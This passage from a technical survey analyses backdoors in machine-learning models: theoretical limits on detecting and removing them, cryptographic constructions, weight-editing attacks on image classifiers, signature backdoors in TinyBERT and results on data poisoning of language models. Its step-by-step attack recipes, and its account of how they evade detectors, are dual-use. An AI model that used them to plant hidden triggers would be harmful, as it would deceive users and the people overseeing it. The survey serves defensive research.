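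The imitation takes about as long as A, plus the time to read the sample. For backdoors, this means that even if Snoogle's model always gives the true label, the bank cannot use queries to rebuild it much faster than it could learn a model from records.

The theorem limits how much computation a mitigator can save, but it does not limit how many labelled records it can save, because the imitation needs a full sample of them and A may need only a few. The theorem also does not apply when the mitigator can rely on a known input distribution. If applications consist of 100 uniformly random bits, a million records cover less than 10^−24 of the possible inputs, and a mitigator designed for uniform inputs may fail on so few. The theorem therefore does not rule out the Fourier-based mitigator described earlier. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a defender who reads the model's weights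 could do better than one who only queries it.

### Labels with no pattern

Uniform inputs do not help if the labels have no structure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider labels that are independent coin flips, so one input's label gives no information about any other's. A mitigator with k records and q queries can do no better than store the labels it has seen in a lookup table and guess the rest.

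A learner without queries can fill an equally large table by drawing about 2(k + q) records, as long as k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs. Some inputs will repeat, but the expected number of distinct inputs is at least half the number of draws.

For example, there are 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. A mitigator with 10,000 records and 200,000 queries knows at most 20% of the labels and has to guess the rest, which gives an error rate of about 40% even if Snoogle's model makes no errors. A learner would reach the same error rate with about 234,000 records.

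This argument uses only the requirement that the purified model be accurate. Adding the security requirement makes queries almost useless, because Snoogle can change its model's answer on any single input without noticeably affecting accuracy, and no other answer can reveal the change. A mitigator that copied queried answers into its table would therefore let Snoogle control those entries. If it instead relied only on its 10,000 trusted records, its error rate would be about 49.5%.

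Coin-flip labels are an extreme case, and they leave open how much structure secure mitigation needs.

### A game with a randomly chosen trigger

A defender who has the model's code might hope to avoid these limits. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use a game to study such a defender. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance, and both players know the class of yes-or-no functions the attacker must choose from.

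1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw random inputs labelled by it.
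5. The defender accepts or rejects the input. Accepting wins if the function is f, and rejecting wins if it is f*.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender who only guesses wins with probability 1/2.

The defender's task in the game is to detect a trigger, which for yes-or-no functions is equivalent to correcting the answer. A defender who knows that the input is the trigger can recover the original answer by reversing the one the function gives.

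The order of moves is essential. Consider a class in which each function returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, it could pick the function that returns 1 on x*, then choose an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether it received f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, so it could only guess. Because the attacker must choose f first, it has to add an irregularity instead of removing one.

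### Defence with unlimited computing power

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class with VC dimension d, the highest confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is far below 1/d, while an attacker who can change about 1/d of the inputs may force it to guess.

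Suppose d inputs are equally likely, the class can label them in every possible way, and their original labels are chosen at random. After the attacker flips the label of one of these inputs, x*, the labels are still random, so nothing distinguishes the flipped label from the others.

For smaller ε, the defender can train its own predictors on labels from the suspect function. The defender draws a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs labelled by that function, uses the sample to predict the label of the given input, and repeats this with fresh samples. On average, at least 80% of the samples contain no input whose label the attacker has changed. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

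With enough repetitions, the defender loses with probability at most about 15dε. For the 20-field scores, where d = 21, setting ε = 10^−5 requires about 20,000 inputs per sample, and the defender wins about 99.7% of games. The defender needs no trusted labels because it uses the suspect function's outputs as labels.

The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs, so in this sense defence is as hard as learning when computation is unlimited. Instead of training predictors, the defender can draw a random function from the class, favouring those that closely agree with the suspect function, and compare the two functions' answers. Christiano and colleagues show that this gives almost the same guarantee, with an extra logarithmic factor.

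### Defence in polynomial time

The prediction method behind the general theorem takes exponential time. If a class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can instead use a polynomial-time learner that, whatever the input distribution, uses random labelled examples to find a function with small error with high probability. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided that ε is below some inverse polynomial in the input length and 1/δ.

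A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2^n functions whose values are independent coin flips. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function f* close enough to the original f, and the defender can safely accept everything. The class is not efficiently learnable because no efficient learner can predict a function's values on inputs it has not seen.

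They also give a version in which the attacker does have valid moves. Each function may have one exceptional input, which its description names, so the defender only has to check whether the given input is that exception. Defence is therefore strictly easier than learning for some classes.

The proof of this separation either gives all the programs access to a shared random function or allows functions that no program can evaluate efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the existence of one-way functions is enough to prove the separation without either condition. They also ask whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length, are efficiently defendable. If computing discrete cube roots is hard, no algorithm can learn such circuits efficiently.

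### Decision trees

Small decision trees are a more natural example in which defence takes less computation than learning. Each internal node checks one input bit, and the path ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can follow an input through the tree and reject it if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

Suppose the original tree sends x* to a leaf at depth ℓ, and the backdoored tree sends it to a leaf at depth ℓ* with a different label. Together, the two paths fix at most ℓ + ℓ* bits. Every input that shares those bits with x* reaches the same two leaves, so the trees' outputs differ on at least a fraction 2^−(ℓ+ℓ*) of all inputs.

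For trees with at most 1,000 leaves, the defender can reject every input that reaches a depth of 21 or more. A random input goes that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−21, or about 0.05%. If ε is below 2^−40, about one in a trillion, the two leaf depths ℓ + ℓ* must add up to more than 40. So if the original leaf is at depth 20 or less, the backdoored leaf is at depth 21 or more, and the defender rejects the trigger. The defender wins at least 99.95% of games by evaluating the tree once.

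Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. The idea does not extend easily to other functions. Thomas Read found a formula that agrees with "approve if the last two bits are both 1" on every input except the one where all bits but the last are 1. With 100 bits, that is one input out of about 10^30.

Writing the exception directly would require a part that tests 99 bits at once and is almost never active. Read's formula instead nests the tests so that every gate receives every combination of values on at least one-eighth of random inputs. A defender who looks for gates with unusual input patterns would find none. Christiano and colleagues suggest that rewriting the formula before this search might expose the exception.

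### Why obfuscation defeats the defender

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. Their attacker changes the answer on only one input.

The attacker uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Its key determines a yes-or-no answer for every input, and the answers look like coin flips to anyone without the key. Puncturing the key at x* produces another key that gives the same answers everywhere else, but the answer at x* still looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

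The original function f is an obfuscated program that contains the full key. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the wrong answer for x*. The proof compares both with an intermediate program that contains the punctured key and the right answer for x*.

- The original and intermediate programs agree on every input. Once the attacker has padded them to equal size, iO ensures that no efficient test can tell them apart.
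- The intermediate and backdoored programs differ only in the answer stored for x*. An efficient test that could tell them apart would distinguish the pseudorandom answer at x* from a coin flip, which the punctured key does not allow.

The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so the defender learns nothing from the trigger alone. An efficient defender therefore wins with probability at most negligibly above one half, even though it has both the entire program and the input.

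### Different rules for attacker and defender

This theorem is compatible with the secure mitigators, which work against any accurate suspect model, because the attacker's and defender's powers differ between the two approaches.

| Question | Secure mitigation | Defendability game |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input? | The attacker | Chance |
| Who picks the input distribution and true labels? | Nature | The attacker |
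| What labelled samples can the defender use? | Trusted records, though some mitigators need them only to check accuracy | Random inputs labelled by the suspect function |
| Can the true labels contain noise? | Yes | No |
| What access does the defender have? | Queries only | The full description |
| What must the defender produce? | An accurate answer that barely depends on which accurate model the attacker supplied | The original function's answer |

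In the obfuscation proof, the attacker controls the labels and makes them look like coin flips, so they have none of the structure that the secure mitigators require. Snoogle cannot do this to a bank whose labels come from actual loan repayments.

The positive results also do not guarantee that a defence that wins the game will protect a bank from an attacker who can choose the application. The game draws its trigger from the ordinary distribution, but the signature backdoor uses signed applications that would practically never occur in ordinary data. A predictor that is accurate on ordinary applications may therefore be wrong on a signed one.

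### Detecting a bad input or answering it correctly

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation when the trainer is honest and the attacker controls only the inputs. The trainer publishes a model f, the attacker responds with a batch of inputs, and the defender acts on the batch. Defence by detection succeeds if f answers nearly all the inputs correctly or the defender flags the batch. Defence by mitigation lets the defender supply its own answers, and succeeds if nearly all of them are correct or the defender flags the batch. Both defences must rarely flag ordinary inputs.

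For classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A defender can turn a detector into a mitigator by returning the model's answers along with the detector's flag. A defender can turn a mitigator into a detector by comparing the mitigator's answers with the model's and flagging the batch if many differ. This comparison reveals the model's errors because each input has only one correct label.

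This comparison fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many correct outputs. Two good models asked to write a refusal letter will usually write different letters, so a difference does not show that either is wrong. A detector can still be used to build a mitigator, but the reverse may not be possible.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that mitigation can be possible where detection is not, by constructing a task in which questions have levels of difficulty. A valid answer to a question at level k is another question at level k + √k or higher, and it must include a proof that someone has collected as many different signatures as the answer's level. Each unencrypted training example supplies one signature, so a model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to about level K. Half of the questions are encrypted, which hides their level.

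An attacker can start with an easy question and repeatedly feed the model's answers back to it. After on the order of √K rounds, the model reaches a question it cannot answer, which the attacker submits in encrypted form. No efficient detector can distinguish this question from an ordinary encrypted one, even with polynomially many extra examples. But a mitigator needs only on the order of √K new examples, or 1,000 when K = 1,000,000, to extend the proofs far enough to answer it.

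The proof assumes strongly unforgeable signatures, short zero-knowledge proofs and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The defender can also collect the extra examples during training if it keeps them secret and out of the published model.

Detection here applies to individual batches of inputs, whereas a backdoor is undetectable if tests of the model cannot reveal it. A bank that has a trustworthy purified classifier can flag any application on which Snoogle's model gives a different answer. This is consistent with undetectability, because without the key the bank may never find such an application. Gluch and Goldwasser do not extend their equivalence to malicious trainers, and they note that it is unclear whether it holds for classification in that case.

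Some classification tasks allow neither defence. In a later version of the paper, Gluch and Goldwasser, joined by Struss, use public-key encryption to turn any learning task with yes-or-no labels into one of these. Suppose every ordinary application to the bank carries an encrypted 0, and an encrypted 1 would reverse the correct decision. The bank can learn the ordinary rule from its records, but an attacker can encrypt a random bit instead. Without the secret key, no efficient defender can recognise the altered application or decide it correctly more often than by guessing. So an honest trainer and a learnable rule are not enough to guarantee a defence.

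### Classes of functions and individual networks

The table lists the assumptions behind each result and what follows from them.

| Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Any input distribution; labels need not follow a rule in the class; defender only queries the model | Queries save essentially no computation compared with learning from records |
| Uniform inputs; coin-flip labels; defender only queries the model | Relearning needs at most about twice as many examples as the mitigator's records and queries combined |
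| Uniform inputs; labels close to a Fourier-heavy function; accurate suspect model | Secure removal is possible with queries and trusted records |
| Random trigger; ε far below 1/d; unlimited computing power | Defence succeeds with high probability |
| Random trigger; efficiently learnable class; sufficiently small ε | Defence succeeds in polynomial time |
| Random trigger; uniform inputs; small decision trees; sufficiently small ε | One evaluation of the tree is enough |
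| Random trigger; all polynomial-size circuits; one-way functions and iO exist | No efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing |
| Honest trainer; classification | Detection is possible exactly when mitigation is |
| Honest trainer; the generative task with hidden levels; the cryptographic tools above exist | Mitigation is possible, but detection is not |
| Honest trainer; classification task with the encrypted bit; secure public-key encryption exists | Neither detection nor mitigation is possible |

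A particular trained network may be repairable even when an impossibility result covers its class. The theorem about polynomial-size circuits rules out a single efficient defence that works for every circuit in the class. That class includes the earlier loan model, which followed a majority of three bits and had a ten-bit trigger. The bank could repair that model with queries and a few hundred trusted records.

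Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. A defender may also know more than the game allows. Anyone with the unpunctured key could expose the backdoor by computing the right answer at x*, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training data and the whole training process might help in a similar way. Proving that a particular downloaded network cannot be repaired would require an argument about that network, its task and the information available to the defender.

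## Undetectable backdoors in working image classifiers

The 2022 proofs of white-box undetectability cover only networks with one hidden layer and random weights. In May 2026, two research groups published attacks on standard image classifiers. Both attacks build on the random ReLU backdoor, which hides extra variance along a secret direction in the weights. One group gives a proof that its backdoor is undetectable, while the other conjectures that its backdoor is. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these attacks as more practical than their own, but say they rely on weaker notions of undetectability, either computational or empirical.

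### Carrying a signal through the last layers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary and colleagues start with an honestly trained classifier. Its encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and one or more fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each class. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers.

1. The attacker searches for a trigger, a faint pattern that shifts the features along a direction s when added to an image.
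2. In the next layer, the attacker picks some units and changes each one's weight vector from w to w + η + ξs. Here η is Gaussian noise and ξ is a random number that differs from unit to unit.
3. The units with the largest positive ξ respond most strongly to the trigger. Together they define the direction that carries the signal into the following layer, where the attacker repeats the step.
4. In the last layer, each unit gives the score of one class. The attacker assigns the largest ξ to the target class.

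If the trigger moves the features by β along s, a changed unit's input changes by βξ, apart from a small effect of the noise. With β = 2, the score of a target class with ξ = 3 rises by 6, and the score of another class with ξ = −1 falls by 2. An ordinary image has only a small component along s, so its scores should change much less.

The experiments use ResNet-18, a common convolutional network; ViT-Small, a small vision transformer; and a simple ConvNet. Only the ConvNet tests whether the signal can pass from one changed layer to another, because it has two fully connected layers and the other networks have one each.

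The trigger is the same for every image, so an observer can recover it by subtraction and reuse it, as with the Fourier backdoor.

### A reference model made with noise

Nobody knows the distribution of honestly pretrained weights, so Choudhary and colleagues construct a distribution to compare against. Their reference model is the original network with the noise η added but without the term ξs. A tester who knows the original weights can subtract them and divide by the noise's standard deviation, τ. Each changed weight vector then comes from one of two distributions:

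N(0, I) for the reference model, or N(0, I + θssᵀ) for the backdoored model.

Here θ is the variance of ξ divided by τ². Telling these distributions apart is the sparse PCA problem, so a tester that could tell the networks apart could also solve that problem. For networks with several changed layers, the proof adds the backdoor to one layer at a time.

The proof also has to show that the reference model is clean. The network's answer for an image stays the same if the noise changes every class score by less than half the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. On the test images, the reference model gave the same answer as the original network 97.2% to 99.97% of the time, and its accuracy differed by at most 0.24 percentage points.

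Eggen and colleagues, who designed the other attack, object that this reference is no longer a naturally occurring model. Choudhary and colleagues address this point in their paper by arguing that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on its outputs, so a sound detector must classify two models the same way if their outputs always match. By this argument, the reference must count as clean even if no ordinary training would produce it.

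That reply works against a detector that must accept every clean model, but a model repository can be stricter. If honest suppliers do not add noise to their weights, the repository loses little by rejecting every model in which it recognises such noise. The obfuscated classifiers of Kalavasis and colleagues have the same weakness.

Eggen and colleagues also point out that the proof assumes ReLU units, which many modern networks no longer use. This limitation affects the argument that the signal survives from layer to layer, but not the argument that the signal is hidden. The limitation matters little for ResNet-18 and ViT-Small, where the changed layer produces the scores directly.

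Another difficulty is that the experiments use a direction that is not sparse in the weights themselves. The attacker calculates it from the main ways the trigger shifts the features, and it becomes sparse only after a rotation. Rotating Gaussian noise does not change its distribution, so the proof still applies if the rotation reveals nothing about the direction. But the tester also has the encoder and could search for triggers and directions as the attacker did. Choudhary and colleagues respond that different starting points lead to different directions, which is plausible but does not follow from the hardness of sparse PCA.

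### Results in nine configurations

Choudhary and colleagues tested each network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), SVHN (house-number digits) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). They then fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean images. The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Data | Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
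|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | Above 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | Above 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT-Small | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
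| GTSRB | ViT-Small | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Most of the attack's success comes from the weight changes. On the original networks, the same triggers produced the target class for 0.3% to 28.6% of images. Success rates on GTSRB had standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points across runs, but an attacker can try several directions and keep one that works well.

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoor in two configurations and had practically no effect in two others. One likely reason is that gradient descent can reduce the signal only if the clean images' features have some component along s, a limit that also applies to the Fourier network's first layer. The average overlap between these features and s, measured as a cosine, was 0.27 to 0.31 for ResNet-18 and 0.11 to 0.18 for ViT-Small, and fine-tuning reduced attack success much more in ResNet-18. The ConvNet fits this pattern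 less well, since its overlap was about 0.2 on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but the backdoor survived on one dataset and almost disappeared on the other.

A bank could tell little from its accuracy figures about which case it was in. A single pass raised the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, almost its original level, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

### Three detectors and a simpler test

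Choudhary and colleagues also ran three detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse searches the input image, FeatureRE searches the features, and UNICORN searches both. Averaged over the nine configurations, the advantage in telling backdoored models from reference models was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, with an overall mean of 0.12.

These averages can overstate how well a detector works because each configuration had only ten models of each kind and the researchers ignored the sign of each difference. A detector that flags a third of all models at random would show an average difference of about 0.17. Over all configurations, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 reference models, so it did no better than guessing. FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, which suggests that it can partly distinguish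 the two kinds, but not reliably enough for a repository to depend on it.

Measuring accuracy works far better in some configurations. The reference models lose almost no accuracy, but the backdoored models lose between 0.2 and 9.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reference models averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6), and backdoored ones averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3). If both sets of results are normally distributed, flagging every model below 85.5% catches about 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags about 2% of reference models, which gives the test an advantage of about 0.93.

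The losses are consistent with the reference computing nearly the same function as the original, but they conflict with the claim that no efficient test can tell the reference from the backdoored model. The theorem covers accuracy tests because the defender can draw images from the data distribution and run the model on them quickly. If such a test tells the two models apart, the attack must have used values of θ for which this version of the sparse PCA problem is easy.

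A buyer who does not know the original model's accuracy cannot set the cut-off so precisely. A backdoor in ViT-Small would also be harder to detect this way, because the model lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy.

### The hardness assumption at real layer widths

The layer widths and signal strengths that Choudhary and colleagues report confirm that the experiments fall outside the range the theorem covers. The sparse PCA problem is presumed hard when θ grows more slowly than

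k√(log d / t),

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, k is the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction and t is the number of changed weight vectors. The table compares this expression, using natural logarithms, with the θ that the attack used.

| Network | Inputs, d | Non-zero entries, k | Changed vectors, t | k√(log d / t) | θ in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 4,096 | 32 | 39 | 15 | 4,100 to 16,400 |
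| ResNet-18 | 512 | 22 | 10 | 17 | 9,200 to 25,600 |
| ViT-Small | 384 | 19 | 10 | 15 | 6,400 to 12,500 |

The signal is hundreds of times stronger than the expression allows, and up to about 1,500 times stronger for ResNet-18. Choudhary and colleagues note that θ/k does not rise with the layer's width and say this is compatible with the theorem's condition. But the condition requires θ to keep shrinking relative to the whole expression as layers get wider, and results from three networks are not enough to establish that.

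A sum-of-squares test, like the one for the random ReLU network, proves that detection is easy. The size of the excess does not prove this by itself, because the condition is asymptotic. In the test, the tester knows the original weights, as the proof allows, and adds up the squares of all the changes in ResNet-18's last layer. In units of the noise variance τ², the total for a reference model is about 5,120, give or take 100. For a backdoored model with θ = 9,200, it averages about 97,000, because the signal is much larger than the noise that is supposed to mask it.

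The attacker could add more noise, but the reference would then often disagree with the original network, which would undermine the other half of the proof. To bring θ down to 17 without weakening the signal, the noise in ResNet-18 would have to be 23 to 38 times larger. The current noise changes the class scores by at most about 0.27 for 99% of test images, so the larger noise would change them by up to roughly 6 to 10. Only changes below half the margin are safe, and the average margin is between 6.6 and 8.1.

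Wider layers would ease the conflict only slowly. If θ stayed at 9,200, with ten changed vectors and k equal to the square root of d, the layer would need about 50 million inputs for the expression to reach θ.

None of this lets a bank detect the backdoor if it lacks the original weights. Pretrained weights have structure of their own, which may make the signal hard to pick out. But the sparse PCA theorem does not prove this, so the attack's secrecy from such a bank is conjectural, as is the secrecy of the attack by Eggen and colleagues.

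### Amplifying a direction the network has learned

The attack by Eggen and colleagues strengthens a direction that already exists in the network's features, rather than adding a random one. A network that distinguishes deer from horses, for example, must have a direction in its features that leads from one class to the other.

The attacker inserts an extra linear layer before the output layer and trains the network normally. The attacker then fits a linear classifier to the features of a source class and a target class. The vector perpendicular to its decision boundary points from one class towards the other, and the attacker keeps only the largest entries to get a sparse vector ν. Next, the attacker multiplies the extra layer's weights by a matrix that would raise their variance along ν from σ² to σ² + θ if the weights were independent Gaussians. Finally, the attacker merges this layer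 into the output layer, so the delivered network has a standard architecture and differs from the clean one only in its output weights.

The researchers tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. Across eight pairs of classes for each network, the trigger succeeded on 85% to 100% of images, averaging 93%. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet-18 and up to three for the transformer.

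Much of this success does not depend on the backdoor. The same triggers worked on the clean networks 53% of the time on average, though this varied greatly between pairs. The backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89% when the goal was to make the transformer classify basophils as eosinophils, two kinds of white blood cell, but only from 96% to 100% when the goal was to make it classify fatty tissue as background.

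The key is also less secret than in the 2022 constructions. Eggen and colleagues concede that a strong tester may know θ and estimate ν, because ν comes from a boundary between two known classes. An outsider with images of both classes could presumably find a similar direction and design a trigger for it. The backdoor's owner may therefore have little advantage over such an outsider, even if nobody can detect the backdoor.

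They argue that the backdoor is undetectable because trained weights already contain strong directions that nobody planted. A tester who finds a spike in the variance cannot easily tell whether it came from the data or from an attacker. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test detects the backdoor well enough to be useful. The conjecture assumes that the tester cannot train clean models for comparison. They also have no rule for choosing a safe value of θ.

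For ResNet-18 and the same two blood cells, weakening the spike by reducing θ to a tenth of its usual value cut attack success from 97% to 24% and left clean accuracy at 98.2%. Increasing θ to ten times its usual value raised attack success to 100%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.7%.

### Pruning, clipping and noise

Eggen and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor by pruning weights, by clipping (limiting the largest weights to a fixed range) and by adding Gaussian noise. They set the strength of each method so that it would reduce clean accuracy by no more than about 5%. The table shows percentages averaged over the eight pairs of classes.

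| Network | Purification | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Lowest success for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 86 | 92 | 85 |
| ResNet-18 | Pruning | 80 | 89 | 66 |
| ResNet-18 | Clipping | 83 | 76 | 35 |
| ResNet-18 | Noise | 83 | 82 | 55 |
| Vision Transformer | None | 90 | 94 | 87 |
| Vision Transformer | Pruning | 87 | 87 | 44 |
| Vision Transformer | Clipping | 88 | 88 | 78 |
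| Vision Transformer | Noise | 86 | 85 | 71 |

They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Attack success should be compared with the trigger's effect on a clean network, and by that measure the conclusion holds for most class pairs but not all. For a ResNet-18 backdoored to classify lymphocytes as debris in tissue images, clipping reduced attack success from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% for the clean network. For erythroblasts and basophils in blood images, it reduced attack success from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% for the clean network. Clipping therefore removed most of the backdoor's added effect in both cases, and the models remained usable, with 84% and 96% accuracy on images without the trigger.

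The researchers also fine-tuned the networks for five epochs, with and without pruning them first, and report that attack success generally stayed high. They note that enough fine-tuning would remove any such backdoor, because it amounts to retraining the model.

Reconstructing the trigger did not work either. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in fewer than half of the runs for each of the 16 pairs. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from many noisy copies of one image, also found triggers that worked for other classes, so it could not reliably identify the attacker's. These methods only inspect the network, so they leave its clean accuracy unchanged.

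### Replacing the changed layers

Both attacks have a weakness that neither paper tests. They leave the encoder untouched, so a defender can reinitialise the fully connected layers and retrain them on trusted images. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, this means fitting about 5,000 parameters, which takes far less computation than training the whole network.

The new layer depends only on the encoder, the defender's images and the defender's random numbers, so it would have exactly the same distribution if the attacker had never changed the weights. The trigger may still cause some errors by shifting the features, but no more often than in an honest network treated the same way. The main drawback is lower accuracy, because a few hundred images may be too few to train a layer as good as the original.

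This guarantee is stronger than that of any tested defence, but it assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the encoder, which a bank cannot verify in a downloaded model. An attacker who expected the bank to replace the last layer could put a backdoor in the encoder instead, although the proof by Choudhary and colleagues would not cover that backdoor.

### Signature checks in running models

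*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements the 2022 signature backdoor by placing a signature checker beside ResNet-18. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixel values, changing each value by at most one intensity level. If the signature is valid, the checker makes the model give a wrong answer.

On CIFAR-10, the model was about 92.3% accurate on ordinary images and 0.8% accurate on images with a valid signature. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures were 80.1% and 1.0%. Accuracy stayed at its normal level when the signature was even one pixel out of position.

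That precision makes the backdoor easy to disable without detecting it. Resizing each image or randomising its lowest-order bits would destroy the signature and barely affect the picture. An attacker could add an error-correcting code, but images have limited space. A signature from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, is about 19,000 bits long, too long to fit into a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values.

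The check can also be slow. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. The model must do this for every image, so a customer who timed ordinary predictions might become suspicious. Black-box undetectability covers only a model's answers, not how long they take.

Ngo and colleagues also use signature checks to prove ownership of a model. They acknowledge that this watermark does not survive distillation, which is consistent with the earlier argument about signature backdoors.

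### Toy networks and language models

van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a master's thesis, built versions of all the main 2022 constructions. The Fourier backdoor worked well on a toy task, deciding whether a point lies inside a circle. Accuracy was 99.4% for the clean network and 99.3% for the backdoored one, and adding the key reduced the latter to 6.6%. Random noise reduced it to 50.2%, so an outsider could also change about half the answers. With only two input values, the key also has no real secrecy.

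The random ReLU network could barely do the same task, with 54.6% accuracy when clean and 52.8% with the backdoor. The key reduced accuracy to 45.3%, but random noise reduced it further, to 43.4%, so the experiment shows no advantage for the key holder.

The thesis also applies signature backdoors to TinyBERT, a language model that classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing. A standard RSA signature added no measurable running time. A version that checks signatures mostly with matrix operations, to look more like part of a neural network, increased the running time from about 0.5 to 3.2 seconds. A hash function built as a network accounted for most of the increase. Van Harskamp had to repair a published design for this function because some inputs made it collapse to a fixed value. The function's security has been studied far less than that of standard hash functions.

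Both versions append the signature to the text as a block of 256 or 192 characters, which a reader would notice at once and a filter could easily remove. The covariance-spike attacks avoid this, but they need a small change to the input that moves the features in the right direction. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether comparable triggers exist for language, where an attacker must replace whole words or characters instead of slightly adjusting pixel values.

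## Why poisoned training data cannot install a cryptographic backdoor

The cryptographic attackers described so far edit the weights or choose the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can do neither may still be able to slip poisoned examples into someone else's training data, and this takes little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes with the size of the training set.

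In October 2026, Kaneko proved that data-poisoning attacks cannot have one kind of cryptographic protection. The proof concerns the verifier, the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. A verifier may accept only one password or an unlimited number of inputs, such as every sentence in a certain style. If there are unlimited triggers, blocking the known ones achieves little, so a defender needs to recover the rule itself. If an attacker could install a pseudorandom function as the verifier, no efficient defender could learn it from examples.

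### Installing a rule means learning it

Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. An attack is poisoning-based in Kaneko's sense if V affects training only through the labels. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, then labels each trigger with a response they choose and every other input with an ordinary response. The attacker may fill D with triggers and may even run the training, but the architecture, settings and random numbers must not depend on V, and the backdoor must work on new inputs from the same D.

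The central lemma follows in four steps.

1. The attacker runs the training procedure on m labelled examples and gets a backdoored model.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model gives the attacker's response on most new triggers and rarely on other inputs.
3. Anyone can therefore classify a new input by running the model and checking for that response. The training procedure has learned V.
4. A defender with m labelled examples from D can run the same procedure on them and get an equally good classifier, with the same probability of success.

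If the model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and activates on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the classifier's error rate is

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

With 10% misses, 2% false activations and equal numbers of triggers and other inputs, the overall error rate is 6%. The two rates matter separately when triggers are rare. If one input in a thousand is a trigger, a classifier that never flags one is wrong only 0.1% of the time but is useless. Rerunning the attacker's procedure avoids this problem because it reproduces both rates.

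If an attacker can install a verifier by poisoning, a defender can reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used, so no efficient poisoning attack can install a verifier that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The obfuscation argument of Christiano and colleagues does not apply here because their attacker chooses the backdoored function directly.

The defender in this proof never looks at the suspect model but must know the training procedure, which Kaneko assumes is public. A defender who doesn't know it can instead use a general learning bound based on the VC dimension, if an efficient learner exists for the class of rules. For a network with 7 billion parameters, that bound could exceed 10^11 examples. The attacks in Kaneko's experiments used at most 10,000 triggers, so the lemma gives a far more useful comparison.

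### Where a secret key could go

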